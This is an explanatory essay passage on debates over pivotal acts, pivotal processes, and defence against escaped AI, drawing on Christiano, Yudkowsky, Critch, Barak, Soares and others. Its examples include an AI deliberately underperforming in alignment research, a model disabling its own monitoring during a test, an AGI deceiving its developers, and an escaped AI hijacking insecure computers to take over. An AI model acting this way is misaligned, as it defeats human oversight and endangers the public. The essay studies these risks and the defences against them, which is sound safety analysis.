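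In alignment research, one AI might propose a test for hidden deception, and another might build a model that deceives people and still passes. Human researchers would then know the test doesn't work, even if they couldn't have invented either the test or the model. Christiano expected AI to make small contributions of ideas and criticism well before it could double the pace of AI research. He also thought research is much easier to check than to produce in virtually every field, whereas he took Yudkowsky to be arguing that people couldn't check an AI's alignment work.

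But AI speeds up other AI research too. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take ten more years to solve and a lethal AI would take eight years to build. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, alignment takes two and a half years and the lethal AI takes two, so the lethal AI still comes first. For alignment to be solved first, AI has to speed up alignment research over 25 percent more than it speeds up other AI research. Christiano acknowledged that faster alignment research doesn't make the problem go away. He was arguing against the idea that an AI improving itself would quickly become lethal while alignment research made no progress.

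A researcher who reviewed Christiano's post for LessWrong's look back at 2022 suspected that AI would help alignment research less than it would help AI research. Developers can train an AI on a task more easily if they can define success precisely, and success may be much easier to define in AI research than in alignment. Christiano had also argued that training weeds out systems that hide their abilities, because developers constantly reward impressive results. The reviewer countered that an AI that learned its skills in an area with plenty of data could still fail on purpose in one with little data, and that alignment research may be such an area.

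In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak also doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve alignment before anyone puts powerful AI to work. He expects no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. He therefore wants developers to spend a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety at all times. This would help with the problem in the example above, because developers could have their AI spend more time on alignment.

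A developer that catches a model trying to switch off its own monitoring during a test could show officials the records to demonstrate the danger. A commenter on Barak's essay thought that catching an AI scheming could change what organizations do. The evidence might then support laws that no AI has to enforce by itself. Christiano thought that restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he put the chances of it well above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances of survival. He therefore saw little reason to prefer a plan in which a laboratory first gains overwhelming power and then imposes the same restrictions.

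Christiano's own pessimism is a reason not to rely on warnings. He thought a strong consensus about the danger probably wouldn't form until AI posed a substantial risk of catastrophe every year. In 2019 he had been undecided about whether humanity would respond well to such a challenge, and Covid made him less confident. One commenter on his post answered that governments' early responses to Covid ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so a bad response to AI isn't inevitable. Another replied that a pandemic is an easier problem, because people have experience of similar diseases, masks are cheap, and a virus can't plan against them. The first commenter thought governments might still take AI more seriously than Covid, because Covid never threatened the power of states.

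"Free energy," a physics term for energy available to do work, here means unprotected resources and unused opportunities, such as insecure computers or profitable work nobody is doing yet. Suppose an escaped AI starts with 0.01 percent of the world's computing power and doubles its share every month by breaking into insecure machines. It would have more than half in just over a year. If aligned AI systems have already found and repaired the flaws in those machines, it can't grow this way. If aligned systems also do most of the profitable work, the escaped AI will find it harder to earn money to buy computers.

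A gradual takeoff helps here. Christiano expected weaker systems to arrive first and change the world that the stronger ones enter. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he wrote, earlier systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. One commenter on the post was not reassured, because he expected dangerous AI to come from a different kind of system than the language models of 2022. Such a system might become able to destroy the world within a couple of years of attracting most researchers' attention, or even before it attracted much attention, so ordinary uses of language models would have done little to prepare anyone for it.

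### How much stronger do the defenders have to be?

The free-energy argument depends on an assumption Christiano had earlier called strategy-stealing, which is that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. Suppose these people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 percent. They could divide into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group could do whatever the unaligned AI does. On average, each group should do as well as the unaligned AI, so people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. They might do even better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

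Barak makes a similar argument about North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. If it had been transported 200 years into the past, it might well have ruled the world, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everything around it. He measures power roughly by computing power, and wants defenders to use more of it than attackers do. In the comments he says the margin should be large, with aligned AI dominating unaligned AI as the United States dominates North Korea. He thinks a balance like the nuclear one between the United States and Russia would be too even.

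Such dominance might not last if safety makes AI less competitive. Suppose aligned systems start with 99 times the capability of unaligned ones, but precautions make them improve at only three-quarters of the speed. Each time the unaligned systems double in capability, they close the gap by a quarter of a doubling, so they catch up after about 26.5 doublings. That takes more than 26 years if their capability doubles every year, a little over two years if it doubles every month, and about six months if it doubles every week. The same handicap is therefore much more manageable in a gradual takeoff than in a very fast one.

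Safety might sometimes make AI more useful. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that nobody can sell an AI system for running a power grid if it keeps acting unsafely. But Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. Customers will insist on the kinds of safety they can see, which may not include protection against an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

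The defenders also have to keep their lead as lethal AI gets cheaper to build. Yudkowsky expected that less and less capable developers would be able to build one. Ordinary defence doesn't stop them from trying, so it has to defeat or contain every lethal AI they build until somebody solves alignment for good.

### Would people allow an adequate defence?

People can copy an unaligned AI's strategy only if they are willing to do what it does. A commenter on Christiano's post gave three reasons why they might leave opportunities for the AI to exploit.

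A government might not trust its own AI, even one that seems aligned, to protect its nuclear weapons, let alone break into an enemy's, whereas an unaligned AI would act without permission.

Laws and norms might also prevent an effective defence. For example, the only defence against self-replicating machines that could destroy all life might be to release other self-replicating machines that patrol the environment, harm wildlife and cross national borders. The commenter doubted that people would do this, even if their AI recommended it.

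Finally, attack and defence may require different abilities, so the defenders can't simply copy the attacker. For example, knowing how to destroy a power grid doesn't help much with defending it. Destruction could be much easier or much harder than protection, depending on the target. The commenter didn't know which was more common, but worried that an unaligned AI could choose the target that was hardest to defend.

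Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022) that defence may require measures nobody would permit. If so, an effective defence would have to include preventing people from building the unaligned AI in the first place, because no acceptable defence would work afterwards. Christiano's alternative would then require something like a pivotal act.

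Another critic at the time imagined that DeepMind builds an aligned AI and uses it carefully, to propose cancer treatments and do well on benchmarks. A few months later, Meta builds an equally capable AI that kills everyone. DeepMind's AI might have prevented this if the company had let it improve itself and prepare defences against every possible attack. But the critic thought a company careful enough to align its AI would probably be too careful to allow this. Others found this implausible, because a company that understood the danger well enough to solve alignment should also understand why it had to use its AI for defence.

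In a more hopeful version, the first aligned AI stays well ahead and builds defences strong enough to protect people from later AIs. It does this without invading anyone's territory, partly by expanding into space, and it offers to trade with other AI developers. That might well work, but few people would call it an ordinary use of AI. The first project would have gained an advantage that nobody else could match, which a gradual takeoff was supposed to make unlikely.

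The law might restrain defenders even when the public supports them, a problem Otto Barten and Sammy Martin consider in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025). A private security company could use AI to protect its clients' computers, but could legally do little beyond that. A police AI could act only after somebody broke the law, and only within its own country. An army could act abroad, but would risk starting a war. Meanwhile, an unaligned AI could steal money, break into servers and manipulate people anywhere.

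Defenders would have some advantages of their own. They could openly hire people, raise money, make public appeals and ask the authorities for help, whereas an escaped AI would have to do much of this in secret. Governments could also change the law, but Barten and Martin note that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves threaten the public, and might not pass unless people already understood the danger.

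### Could one failure undo every success?

Barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. But they warn that an attacker may need to succeed in only one area. Excellent computer security, for example, doesn't help much against an engineered disease. If success in biology alone were enough for an AI to take over, it could then dismantle the other defences.

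A commenter on Barak's essay raised a related objection: if superintelligent AI compresses a hundred years of technological progress into five, many dangerous technologies will arrive close together, and defenders will have to find an answer to each quickly. Suppose there are ten, and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each. Their chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60 percent. If they had a 99 percent chance of stopping each, it would be about 90 percent.

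Barak answers that attackers have limits too. He expects that if most superintelligent AI is aligned, aligned AI will usually discover a dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He does not claim that defence is certain to succeed, and he accepts that unaligned AI could cause massive harm.

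The commenter agreed that a defence probably exists against most technologies, but thought that people might not be able to build it in time. People in 1825 could not have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth, even though deflecting one is physically possible. For a few technologies, the only defence might be to prevent anyone from using them, perhaps through mass surveillance.

Barak's argument also depends on most AI systems being aligned. Another commenter pointed out that if developers all use methods with the same flaw, all their systems may turn out unaligned, and the defenders could lose their large majority at once. A third commenter thought this less likely across companies, because different companies' AI systems would have different values.

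These disagreements are hard to settle without knowing how capable the attacker is. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, thought their defences could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans far better than any human. He expected them to add months or years of safety, which he thought might still be crucial. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so the world might remain in danger even after somebody solves alignment.

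### Does AI already help defenders?

AI now helps defenders find flaws in software, as GPT-6 Cyber did in the Firefox browser. OpenAI offered that model only to approved security customers, who can therefore look for flaws before most attackers have a similar tool. If open-weight models stay as far behind in cybersecurity as they were in October 2026, and nobody steals the closed models, defenders get about half a year to fix the flaws they find before anyone can download a model with similar skills.

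This is a small case of using up free energy, since each repaired flaw leaves an escaped AI one fewer way to gain computing power. But known flaws can go unrepaired for years. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and according to Barak, many systems still used MD5 in 2020. He argues that AI discoveries will help only if people have already built ways to use them, such as a secure system for sending repairs to millions of computers.

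Software is also an unusually favourable field for defenders. A company can send the same repair to every customer at almost no cost, whereas a new vaccine must go through trials, factories and clinics. Success in repairing browsers is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could stop an engineered disease, and it does not show how defenders would fare against an AI more capable than their own. Barten and Martin do connect defensive AI with the debate over pivotal acts, but they offer analysis rather than test results, and they acknowledge using AI to write part of their post.

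### An "AI defense system"

The researcher who reviewed Christiano's post for LessWrong took a position between his and Yudkowsky's. The reviewer shared some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which relies on too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. They preferred the term "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI.

This term leaves open whether one project, a government or many organizations run the system, and whether it works by a single intervention or constant protection. But alignment researchers still have to meet one of Yudkowsky's demands, which is to produce an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in such a system. Making weak systems behave well isn't enough. Somebody also has to plan the defence, whereas Christiano hoped much of it would come from uses of AI that people already had reasons to pursue.

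The reviewer thought a pivotal act made more sense if takeoff was fast enough for one actor to build transformative AI while nobody else was close. The reviewer considered a fairly fast takeoff plausible, partly because human thinking seems to have several important features that current AI lacks. Each might require a real discovery, which would make progress come in spurts. The same reasoning led the reviewer to expect powerful AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did.

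The other reason was self-improvement. Christiano had modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the last. Capability on such a curve is proportional to

1 / (time left until the curve becomes vertical).

The reviewer suggested that there might be two of these curves. One is for AI that helps researchers in everyday ways, such as by improving their tools. The other is for AI designed specifically to improve itself, which starts out worse but rises sooner. Suppose the self-improving kind overtakes when it has two years left and the everyday kind still has twelve. The next doubling then takes one year instead of six. Capability does not jump when the curves cross, so anyone tracking only capability would have little warning that the time left to prepare defences had fallen from twelve years to two.

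Christiano's case also depended on when he expected all this to happen. In the comments on his 2022 post, he put the chance of a singularity, meaning runaway technological progress, at about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter who expected it sooner described what these odds seemed to imply for 2035. People would still be in charge and would have plenty of cheap, capable AI to help them. Minor disasters would have served as warnings, there would probably be international treaties, and there would be ten times as many experienced, first-rate alignment researchers. The commenter thought such a world had a better than even chance of turning out well, but didn't expect it to come about. The commenter argued that if Christiano came to think a singularity by 2030 was as likely as not, he should also expect a faster takeoff, fewer useful warnings and less help from governments.

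By November 2026, Christiano thought superintelligence might be only a year away. If so, aligned AI would have about a year to do what the commenter, in describing 2035, had imagined it doing over more than a decade.

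## What is wrong with planning to act alone, whatever the speed of takeoff?

A project that plans to act alone gives everyone else a reason to distrust it and race against it. It also makes a decision for the whole world, and may get it wrong. Both problems would remain even if a fast takeoff gave one company the power to act. Andrew Critch described the distrust and the racing in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*.

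Critch objects to pivotal acts in which an AI company forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. By "forcibly" he means violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. A company might have its AI hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to destroy their chips without directly harming anyone. It might flood the media with automated campaigns to get competitors shut down legally, or show what its AI can do and tell competitors to shut down "or else". The same objection would apply to Bensinger's uploaded researchers once they interfered with other people's projects.

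### The harm a plan does before anyone acts

A company would have to spend several years preparing for a pivotal act, and Critch argues that the preparations do harm even if the act never happens. The company needs employees who will accept a highly adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Such employees find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions stop wanting to work with them.

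The company's employees would also come to distrust one another. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and people move between it and other institutions. A new employee who voices an opinion common outside the company may seem likely to betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch expected this to make rash decisions hard to prevent.

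Competitors would probably hear of the plan from former employees. They would have reason to fear for their property, and for their own safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. They would also expect whoever finished first to control the future and decide which theory of alignment to rely on. Critch thought this would make everyone more desperate and more willing to take risks. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and wants to spend all four making its AI safe. If a frightened rival saves two months by cutting its own safety work, the leader has only two months left.

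One commenter doubted that such plans make racing much worse, because companies already have many other reasons to race. That seems right about how fast companies race, but ordinary competition doesn't make them afraid that a rival will physically attack them. Critch's claims are predictions, and he gives no example of a company that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. He reports that the leading AI companies did not seem to hold this view.

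Another reader complained that the post could spread distrust by presenting worried people's plans so negatively. Critch thought talk of such plans was already dangerous, because people at events joked about melting chip factories, and a listener who couldn't tell they were exaggerating might be badly frightened.

### Does the leader have to do everything itself?

Critch sets out the argument he rejects in three steps:

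1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". Somebody may have to stop the other projects, but it doesn't follow that the leader must. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential, neutral outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help regulate AI.

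The third step also needs the premise that nobody else will act in time, but most supporters of a pivotal act believe this. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* said that they weren't committing a fallacy and were just much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions.

Another commenter defended this pessimism with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. The commenter expected AI to be harder to ban, because everyone knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice and the industry makes far more money. A year later the same commenter admitted that the comment had aged somewhat badly, because governments had moved slightly closer to banning work that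 makes AI more capable, though there was still no ban and none seemed likely.

Demonstrations can also backfire. One commenter expected impressive AI to attract far more investment than regulation. Another warned that a demonstration powerful enough to make governments listen might start an arms race.

The commenter who raised gain-of-function research also complained that Critch had listed the costs of planning to act alone without comparing that plan with the alternative. The commenter thought that aiming to act alone made success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. Suppose a lone project has a 10 percent chance of ending the danger and a joint effort has a 0.1 percent chance. If distrust and racing cut the lone project's chance to 1 percent, it is still ten times as likely to succeed as the joint effort. But if the joint effort's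 chance is also 10 percent, the same cut leaves the lone project only a tenth as likely to succeed. Neither Critch nor the commenter gave evidence for any such numbers.

A third participant suggested combining the two approaches. A company would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to shut down dangerous projects, and shut them down itself only if governments refused. Someone replied that this was reasonable but warned that it could easily become the original plan, since the company would decide when to stop persuading. Competitors would also have much the same reason to fear the company, because it would still be preparing to attack them.

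Someone else proposed a contract in which AI developers would promise in advance to stop their own projects if the creators of the first AGI asked them to. In return, the creators would promise to treat them well. The creators would then need to use force only against developers that refused to sign or broke the contract.

### Who should be able to shut down dangerous hardware?

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a reckless country is building one. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and would do less other damage than explosives. But he doesn't think AI companies should be the ones planning to build them. If a company has its AGI design or carry out the attack, the AGI might deceive the company about what the attack will do.

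Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch conceded that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were watching from outside the universe. But he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive, and he later proposed a pivotal process as the alternative in *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*.

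On the EA Forum, the commenter who had denied that supporters were committing a fallacy added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, because telling worried people that shutting down dangerous AI is the UN's job achieves nothing if they can't persuade the UN to care. This is a fair criticism, since Critch specifies who should have the devices but not how to get anyone to build them. However, it doesn't make an AI company a better choice. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful, and thought that urging it on companies one has little influence over could be especially bad.

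Critch had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and another commenter objected to the word "legitimate" because calling something illegitimate blurs different complaints together, as if each implied all the others. For example, critics of a Covid test developed in 2020 might say that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, that the regulator hasn't approved it, or that the developer's boss won't allow it. Critch called this his favourite feedback on the post and changed his wording to describe regulatory efforts by "a broader base of consensual actors".

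Someone who calls a pivotal act illegitimate might mean that the company carrying it out has no legal authority, that the people affected never agreed, that nobody can hold the company to account, or that other countries will resist. A government could give the company legal authority without fixing any of the other problems. An act that nearly everyone in the world supported might still be illegal.

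A further reply treated the choice between acting alone and persuading others as a matter of degree. The extremes are a person who can build a godlike aligned AI in a basement without any political support, and one with so much political power that they don't need AI. Any realistic plan needs both AI capability and political support, and the more political support it has, the weaker and safer its AI can be. Critch welcomed this reply because most of the discussion had presented an either-or choice.

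### What if several careful groups could act?

One commenter agreed that people shouldn't found companies to carry out pivotal acts, but thought that a good person who happens to gain the ability should use it. The commenter argued that a norm against acting restrains only good people, since bad people who want power will ignore it. The commenter recognized that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but said it would have to weigh that risk against the risk that someone else would build an unaligned AI while it waited. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased when weighing these risks.

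Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a bias that arises even if every team is honest and careful. Suppose several groups can each take the same step, and it takes only one of them to make it happen. Each wants to do it only if it would benefit everyone, but each may misjudge. If the step is actually harmful, the most optimistic group decides whether it happens. With *N* groups that each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, and whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

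1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten groups could carry out a pivotal act and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 40 percent. With twenty groups it is about 64 percent. The risk also builds up if the groups gain the ability one at a time. If the leading company decides against acting, the next company may face the same choice a few months later, and then the one after that, so a long lead doesn't remove the problem.

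The 40 percent figure is too high if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance would stay at 5 percent. AI companies hire from the same small field, and their staff read much of the same research, so their judgements are probably not independent.

People consider a pivotal act because they fear that one of many developers will be fatally careless, and the same formula supports that fear. The curse is therefore a reason to decide collectively both whether to carry out a pivotal act and whether to run a powerful AI. It doesn't show that a careful group should do nothing while careless ones decide for themselves.

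Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They can share their information, demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to the group even if they disagree with it. In one of their models, both the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate of it typically vary by about one unit. A person who is the only one able to act should do so if their estimate is above zero, but if four people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above one.

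They find that a majority vote also works well in their model, but a vote limited to those able to act leaves out anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea. A vote among companies with AGI would similarly exclude companies and countries that had decided AGI was too dangerous to build, along with nearly everyone the act would affect.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken refusal can then block a good idea. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly vetoing a good worldwide ban on dangerous AI, the chance of at least one veto would be about 23 percent.

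Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

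Ellsberg's example is also a poor guide to pivotal acts. Other people could respond to a mistaken leak, but they might not survive a pivotal act that went wrong, since, according to Yudkowsky himself, such an act requires an AI able to kill everyone.

### Ending the danger without choosing the future

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (October 2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI, responds to the complaint that a pivotal act would give a few people too much control. Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since he doesn't think there is one, he concludes that whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe has to do it. But he agrees that this group must not decide how the future goes. He thinks it should end the danger and then leave the larger questions to a healthy process in which people's moral views can keep developing.

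Soares asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to make their morality permanent. He thinks it would be just as tragic for any modern society to make its own morality permanent, and doesn't think an immediate, binding vote of all humanity would avoid the problem. Once nobody can destroy the world with AI, there is no need to hurry the choice of which values should last. MIRI's 2017 strategy included a stable period to give humanity time for that choice.

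Soares is fairly optimistic about the handover because he expects that people competent enough to align an AGI would probably also see why they shouldn't impose their own values. He says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid doing so. But those researchers may not be in charge of the first aligned AI. Whoever is in charge would choose the process and decide when to give up control, and Soares describes no outside body that could force them to give it up.

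His distinction also leaves part of the legitimacy objection unanswered. A group that prevents everyone else from building powerful AI has already decided what research people may do and which countries can compete. Even if it had good reasons and has no views about the distant future, nobody outside the group had any say in that decision.

One reader objected that no handover process is neutral, because people's values could develop in many directions and whoever designs the process affects which ones they take. A defender of the post answered that Soares asked only that the group's values count for no more than anyone else's. On this reading, the group can reduce but not eliminate its influence on the future.

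Another reader called planning a pivotal act "risky and dangerous", because nobody yet knows whether a worldwide collaboration is feasible. Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that AI might go from matching the best human scientists to surpassing all of them within one to five years, whereas most hopes for governance seemed to depend on having about fifty. The reader thought fifty years was too pessimistic. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed one in 1972, while the New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. So governments can sometimes agree within five years, though in both cases they had spent much longer than that learning about the weapons.

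### How different is a pivotal act from a coup?

An AI able to stop every other AI project could also let a ruthless group take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who plan a coup normally need help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems that obey a few people can do the same work, much of this protection against coups disappears.

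Preparations for a pivotal act might look almost the same from outside as preparations for a coup. In both cases, a small group secretly controls a powerful AI and gets ready to overcome anyone who resists. They differ in what the group wants and whether it later gives up its power, but outsiders cannot check either in advance. Someone planning a coup could claim to be planning a pivotal act, and might even believe it.

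A coup attempt might also help a misaligned AI take over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other people to control the AI at the same time. If the AI then handed the power to them, the commenter would count this as some evidence that alignment was working, but a misaligned AI would have had an excellent opportunity to keep it. A secret pivotal act would create the same opportunity, because a project that hides from its government also hides from people who might notice that its AI was deceiving it.

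### Would the AI refuse?

Developers can train their AI to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values the company wants Claude to have. As the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

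If Claude followed this rule, it would probably refuse to carry out the acts that worried Critch. A company that secretly destroyed its competitors' chips would break the law in many countries and gain power over anyone else who wanted to build AI. In the constitution, Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request, or to influence people through deception or manipulation. It warns that users may divide a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Even so, Claude might not recognize every piece, since designing a device that disables chips could look like ordinary defence research.

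Some acts are harder to classify. Claude might reasonably help a government enforce a treaty against a company in that government's territory. Helping to build brain emulations for alignment research wouldn't obviously concentrate power either, but using them to stop other countries' projects might. How to classify these acts depends on what "illegitimate" means, so the complaint about Critch's wording applies here too. Claude would have to decide whether legal authority is enough if the people affected never agreed.

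A project that followed Soares's advice could argue that it would give up its power once the danger had passed. A would-be dictator could make the same argument, so Claude would protect better against coups if it never accepted it. But Claude would then also refuse to carry out a unilateral pivotal act that really would save everyone. MIRI wanted an AI that reliably does the task its operators give it, whereas protection against coups requires an AI that sometimes refuses its own makers.

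The rule wouldn't stop a determined developer. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic doesn't say who may change the document or must approve changes. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for aligning the model, which doesn't bind the company or make it legally liable. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. A company that wanted to carry out a pivotal act could rewrite the rule or train another model without it. But some of its employees would have to do that work, and any of them could refuse or warn outsiders.

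## Can many institutions achieve together what a pivotal act would achieve alone?

Many institutions could in principle end the acute risk period together, and they could probably do it with weaker AI than a single project would need. But they would need more time and far more agreement, and they might have to use force against anyone who refused to take part. Critch made the case for trying in *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, published in June 2022 shortly after *AGI Ruin*. He had already argued that planning to act alone does harm even before anyone acts. He still wanted humanity to make a large change of course, but he didn't want any single person, institution or AI system to make all of it.

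### One outcome, two ways to reach it

Critch calls the safer state of the world a pivotal outcome, whoever brings it about. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of electromagnetic pulse devices, like those he had proposed in April, also disables any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI.

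If one institution imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. But suppose one company designs the devices, others manufacture them, each government installs them on its own territory, and software firms repair their own products. Critch calls this a pivotal process, even though the finished system could be identical.

Critch said this system needed many more details and improvements, and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would work.

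Critch thinks a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece. If the devices wrongly shut down a hospital's computers in the first country to install them, other countries can wait for a better design. A company that had to act before its rivals could respond couldn't test its plan this way. Critch also thinks a process is easier, because nobody would alarm everyone else by planning to transform the world alone, and a laboratory wouldn't have to hire people who think like "villains", a term he takes from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher.

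Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no harmless AI could stop all the others by itself. But where Yudkowsky concluded that somebody has to align a more powerful AI, Critch concluded that nobody should be asking a single AI or institution to stop all the others.

He admits that reaching an outcome through many actors is usually harder, and that humanity may fail to solve the coordination problems involved. He claims only that a process is safer and more practical than an act, which could be true even if both would probably fail.

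### What would the immune system have to do?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AI would have to rewrite the world's software to make it impossible to hack. He also asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wondered whether the plan involved a world dictatorship with AI drones that kill uncooperative leaders. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs because he wanted to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

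Yudkowsky is right that the short description leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the computers that are running a rogue AI. A country that refuses inspectors leaves a gap in monitoring that others can't close without its consent. But it doesn't follow that monitoring requires a dictatorship, since many countries accept international nuclear inspections without a world government.

A commenter with a career in hardware and software disputed the need for superhuman AI. Engineers can already build computers that are extremely hard to attack remotely. They run only code in permanent memory, accept very few kinds of message, and check their results against those of other computers. They can't do most of what people want from a laptop, but they could control a satellite or a pulse device.

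A system for detecting rogue AI is harder to protect, because it has to read whatever an attacker sends. The commenter sketched a design in which many machines inspect internet traffic and can send only alerts in a fixed format to a central computer, which has no connection to the wider internet. Each machine also signals that it is still working, perhaps a hundred times a second. A person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it. An attacker who took over one of these machines could send a false alert or hold back a true one, but couldn't easily take over the central computer.

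Even a detector that nobody can hack might fail to recognize a rogue AI, and the commenter wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour. Another participant pointed out that an inaccurate detector will either shut down computers that aren't running a rogue AI or miss ones that are. Making it accurate would probably take frequent software updates, and each update gives an attacker another way to hack it.

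If the system checks 10,000 data centres once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million, it will wrongly flag three or four data centres every year. The commenter who sketched the design thought a pulse device would probably be a kind of missile with a small explosion, and asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. A process has an advantage over an act here, because if each country operates the devices on its own territory, a false alarm destroys valuable equipment but isn't an attack by a foreign power.

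### Do more steps make failure more likely?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but thought people should compare many options, and choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. He expected that some more local, act-like step would be necessary. He also worried that a plan with many steps and participants would make it hard to see which step saves the world, and so hard to spot the plan's flaws, and that decisions by committee might delay a promising project until it was too late.

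If ten institutions must all succeed and each has an independent 90 percent chance, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent, which is worse than a single project with an even chance. But extra participants can provide backups. If any one of three safeguards would be enough and each has an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88 percent. Critch's immune system has features of both cases. An escaped AI might have to get past several layers of computer security, but one large country without pulse devices might be enough to shelter it.

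Bensinger also noted that a "safer" policy can mean one that is less likely to cause harm or one that is less likely to be followed by harm. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked tests they hadn't approved. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but in his view the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for everyone's agreement is less likely to destroy the world, but somebody else might destroy it while the project waits.

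In 2022 he was keen to slow down the whole AI field if this could be done without conflict. But he thought that adding unnecessary steps for the most careful project once it was building and using AGI would be like suicide, because less careful projects would already be faster. This is a strong objection to an agreement that binds only careful developers, but a much weaker one to an agreement that slows everybody equally, though that kind is harder to reach.

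Bensinger also objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, a complaint he directed more at Critch's April post. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that humanity will never need a pivotal act, it will be unprepared in the other 10 percent of cases if people have stopped talking about them. He thought many people who believed in pivotal acts were already keeping quiet, and he wanted researchers to debate specific plans and fallbacks openly. He thought most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, and that if the future is saved, there is only about a 2 to 5 percent chance that processes will be what saves it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who expects more continuous change, gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

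Bensinger's complaint is partly compatible with Critch's. Researchers can study pivotal acts in public without any company hiring people to carry one out, and most of the harms Critch described come from companies that plan such an act. He also thought careless talk about such plans was dangerous, though.

### A more detailed plan

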